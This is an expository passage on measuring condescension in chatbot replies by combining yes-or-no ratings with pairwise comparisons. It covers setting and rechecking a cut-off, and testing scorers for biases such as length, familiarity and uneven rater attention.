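Comparisons only order the replies, but yes-or-no ratings can show where people start to call a reply condescending. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a model called SCoRa, which treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose value *θ*₀ the model learns. For yes-or-no ratings, *θ*₀ is a threshold that all raters share. A reply at *θ*₀ gets a "yes" half the time, so *θ*₀ is a natural cut-off on the same scale as the comparisons. The model can also use features of the items to score new ones. The paper proves that raising a rating never lowers that item's score relative to *θ*₀. It also proves that when ratings and comparisons have a limited range, changing one answer can move the scores by only a limited amount.

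They tested the method on simulated judgments of 100 items. When all errors mattered equally and raters judged randomly chosen items, ratings, comparisons and a mixture gave similar results, though comparisons did slightly better. The mixture did better when the highest items mattered most and the ratings came first, so that the comparisons could focus on those items. In one case, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, and items in the same group tended to have similar scores. Spending the whole budget on either ratings or comparisons gave a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true values, while splitting it gave over 0.9. Any split that gave at least 10% of the budget to each worked about equally well.

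The mixture does better because ratings take little effort to collect but compare every item with the same point, so they poorly distinguish items far above it. A designer who needs a cut-off can do the same, using ratings to find the replies near the cut-off and comparisons to order them. The simulated raters followed the model and shared one value of *θ*₀, but real raters differ in severity. The designer should therefore give each rater a separate threshold, as in the many-facet Rasch model, and decide whose threshold the chatbot will use.

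### Setting a cut-off

Suppose the designer wants to hold back any reply that at least half of users would call condescending. Representative raters answer yes or no for each of the five replies. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the true threshold is 1.5, the expected answers are as follows.

| Reply | Scale value | Raters who say "condescending" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7% |
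| B | 0.5 | 16% |
| C | 1 | 31% |
| D | 2 | 69% |
| E | 3.5 | 98% |

The designer can estimate the unknown threshold from the answers. On the normal curve, 31% corresponds to half a unit below the threshold, and 69% to half a unit above it. Replies C and D therefore both imply a threshold of 1.5. With 100 independent answers for each reply, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.36 to 1.64. The chatbot should send A, B and C and hold back D and E.

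Scores for new replies are less certain, because the scorer also makes errors. The designer can estimate the size of these errors by comparing the scorer's predictions for held-out replies with values fitted from human judgments. If the typical error is 0.4, combining it with the uncertainty of the cut-off gives a standard error of about 0.41. A draft that scores 1.7 is above the cut-off, but there is only about a 69% chance that its true value is too, if errors are roughly normal and no other information is available.

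The designer can therefore use three zones instead of two. If the chatbot sends drafts that are below the cut-off with 95% probability and holds back those that are above it with 95% probability, the limits are about 0.8 and 2.2. A person would check the drafts in between, or the chatbot would write new ones. Based on the scorer alone, C and D would both fall into the middle zone.

If nobody can check the uncertain drafts, the limit should depend on how bad each mistake is. If sending a condescending reply is three times as bad as holding back an acceptable one, it is better to hold back a draft whenever the probability that it is condescending exceeds one in four, which means a limit of about 1.2 instead of 1.5. Neither the comparisons, which provide the scale, nor the ratings, which provide the threshold, measure how bad each mistake is.

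### Rechecking after a change

Retraining a scorer can move its zero and unit even if it still ranks cases in the same order. Suppose the new version scores A at −0.5 and C at 0.3. One unit of the original scale is now 0.8, and the cut-off of 1.5 becomes −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. If the designer forgets to convert it, the chatbot will send every reply with a new score below 1.5, including D, which now scores 1.1. Rescoring the anchors after every update prevents this mistake.

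Rescaling isn't enough if the replies have changed. A new chatbot may be condescending in ways that the training data didn't include, and the scorer can miss this while still scoring all the anchors correctly. The designer should regularly have people compare the anchors with a random sample of new replies, plus extra replies near the cut-off.

Users' standards can also change. Suppose raters still rank the anchors in the same order and choose between each pair in the same proportions, but 50% now call C condescending, up from 31%. The scale has stayed the same, and the threshold has moved down to 1. The designer can keep the scorer but needs a new cut-off.

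### Checking what the scale measures

A scorer can predict comparisons well and still measure the wrong thing. One check is to compare its scores with an independent measure of the same concept. Experts had directly rated the negativity of the advertisements that Licht and colleagues used. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scale from the workers' comparisons, and for fear of immigration the correlation was 0.77. This is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses, but experts and workers could also agree because they share a bias.

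Another check compares groups of items that should differ. Replies that users complained were patronizing should score higher than replies they thanked the chatbot for, and replies that writers made condescending on purpose should score higher than the same writers' respectful ones. A scorer that fails this test is probably useless, but passing it doesn't prove much. If the patronizing replies are also longer, a scorer that measures only length will pass.

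Checking which properties predict the scores can reveal problems of this kind. Bussing and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to judge sections as easier to understand when they gave authority to a government agency, but human coders showed no significant tendency to do so. Human coders also found one section considerably easier than GPT-4 did. That section is largely a list of historical records with unfamiliar names, which a reader doesn't need to recognize to understand it, so GPT-4 may have confused unfamiliarity with complexity. The researchers limited the effect of length by choosing sections of 1,000 to 1,200 characters.

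None of the goodness-of-fit checks for Bradley-Terry models can rule out such a bias. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds that a rater picks *x* over *y* as

*η* + *β* × (*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)).

Here *R* is the value a rater would give after careful thought, *β* is how much attention the rater pays, and *η* is a bias towards one of the items. If attention is the same for every pair and the bias equals *b*(*x*) − *b*(*y*), where each *b* depends only on its own item, then a Bradley-Terry scale with the values *βR*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) fits the choices perfectly.

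For example, suppose raters hardly notice the condescension in D because its congratulations are a familiar stock phrase. If *β* is 1 and this familiarity lowers D's apparent value by 1.5, the fitted values of A to E are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 3.5. D now ties with B and falls below the cut-off. Yet the log-odds add up exactly in every triangle, and the model predicts held-out pairs perfectly. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of D's value more precise without correcting the error.

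Uneven attention can also reverse the order of items on the fitted scale. In one of Xing's examples, three items have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters pick the first over each of the others 60% of the time, but they pick the second over the third 88% of the time because that difference is easier to see. The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second item above the first because the second wins more comparisons in total. A test of fit could detect the problem, because the log-odds of picking the first over the third don't equal the sum of the log-odds for first over second and second over third, as the model requires.

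Real judgments show signs of both effects. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive to the difference as others'. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with about the same rise in the log-odds of choosing it as one step in accuracy. People may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it, so this doesn't prove that looking caused the choice. In votes on pairs of chatbots, Xing also found slightly more cyclic disagreement than chance would produce (*p* = 0.008), which rules out a single scale as an exact description. But the votes came from many people and prompts, so uneven attention is only one possible cause.

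Controlled edits can expose a bias that is fully consistent with the model. To test for familiarity, the designer can replace the stock phrase in D with fresh wording that offers the same congratulations. To test for length, the designer can make a reply wordier without explaining anything more, since extra explanation can itself be condescending. Raters who have plenty of time and know what changed should confirm that each edit kept the level of condescension the same. If the scorer's average still moves by 0.5, length or wording affects the score as much as the whole difference between A and B.

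The opposite test, which is just as important, is to add a condescending remark and cut other words to keep the length the same. This should raise the score. If neither kind of edit changes the score, the scorer is insensitive rather than unbiased. When a test reveals a bias, the designer can add the edited replies to the training data with careful judgments, then repeat the test with edits that are not in that data.
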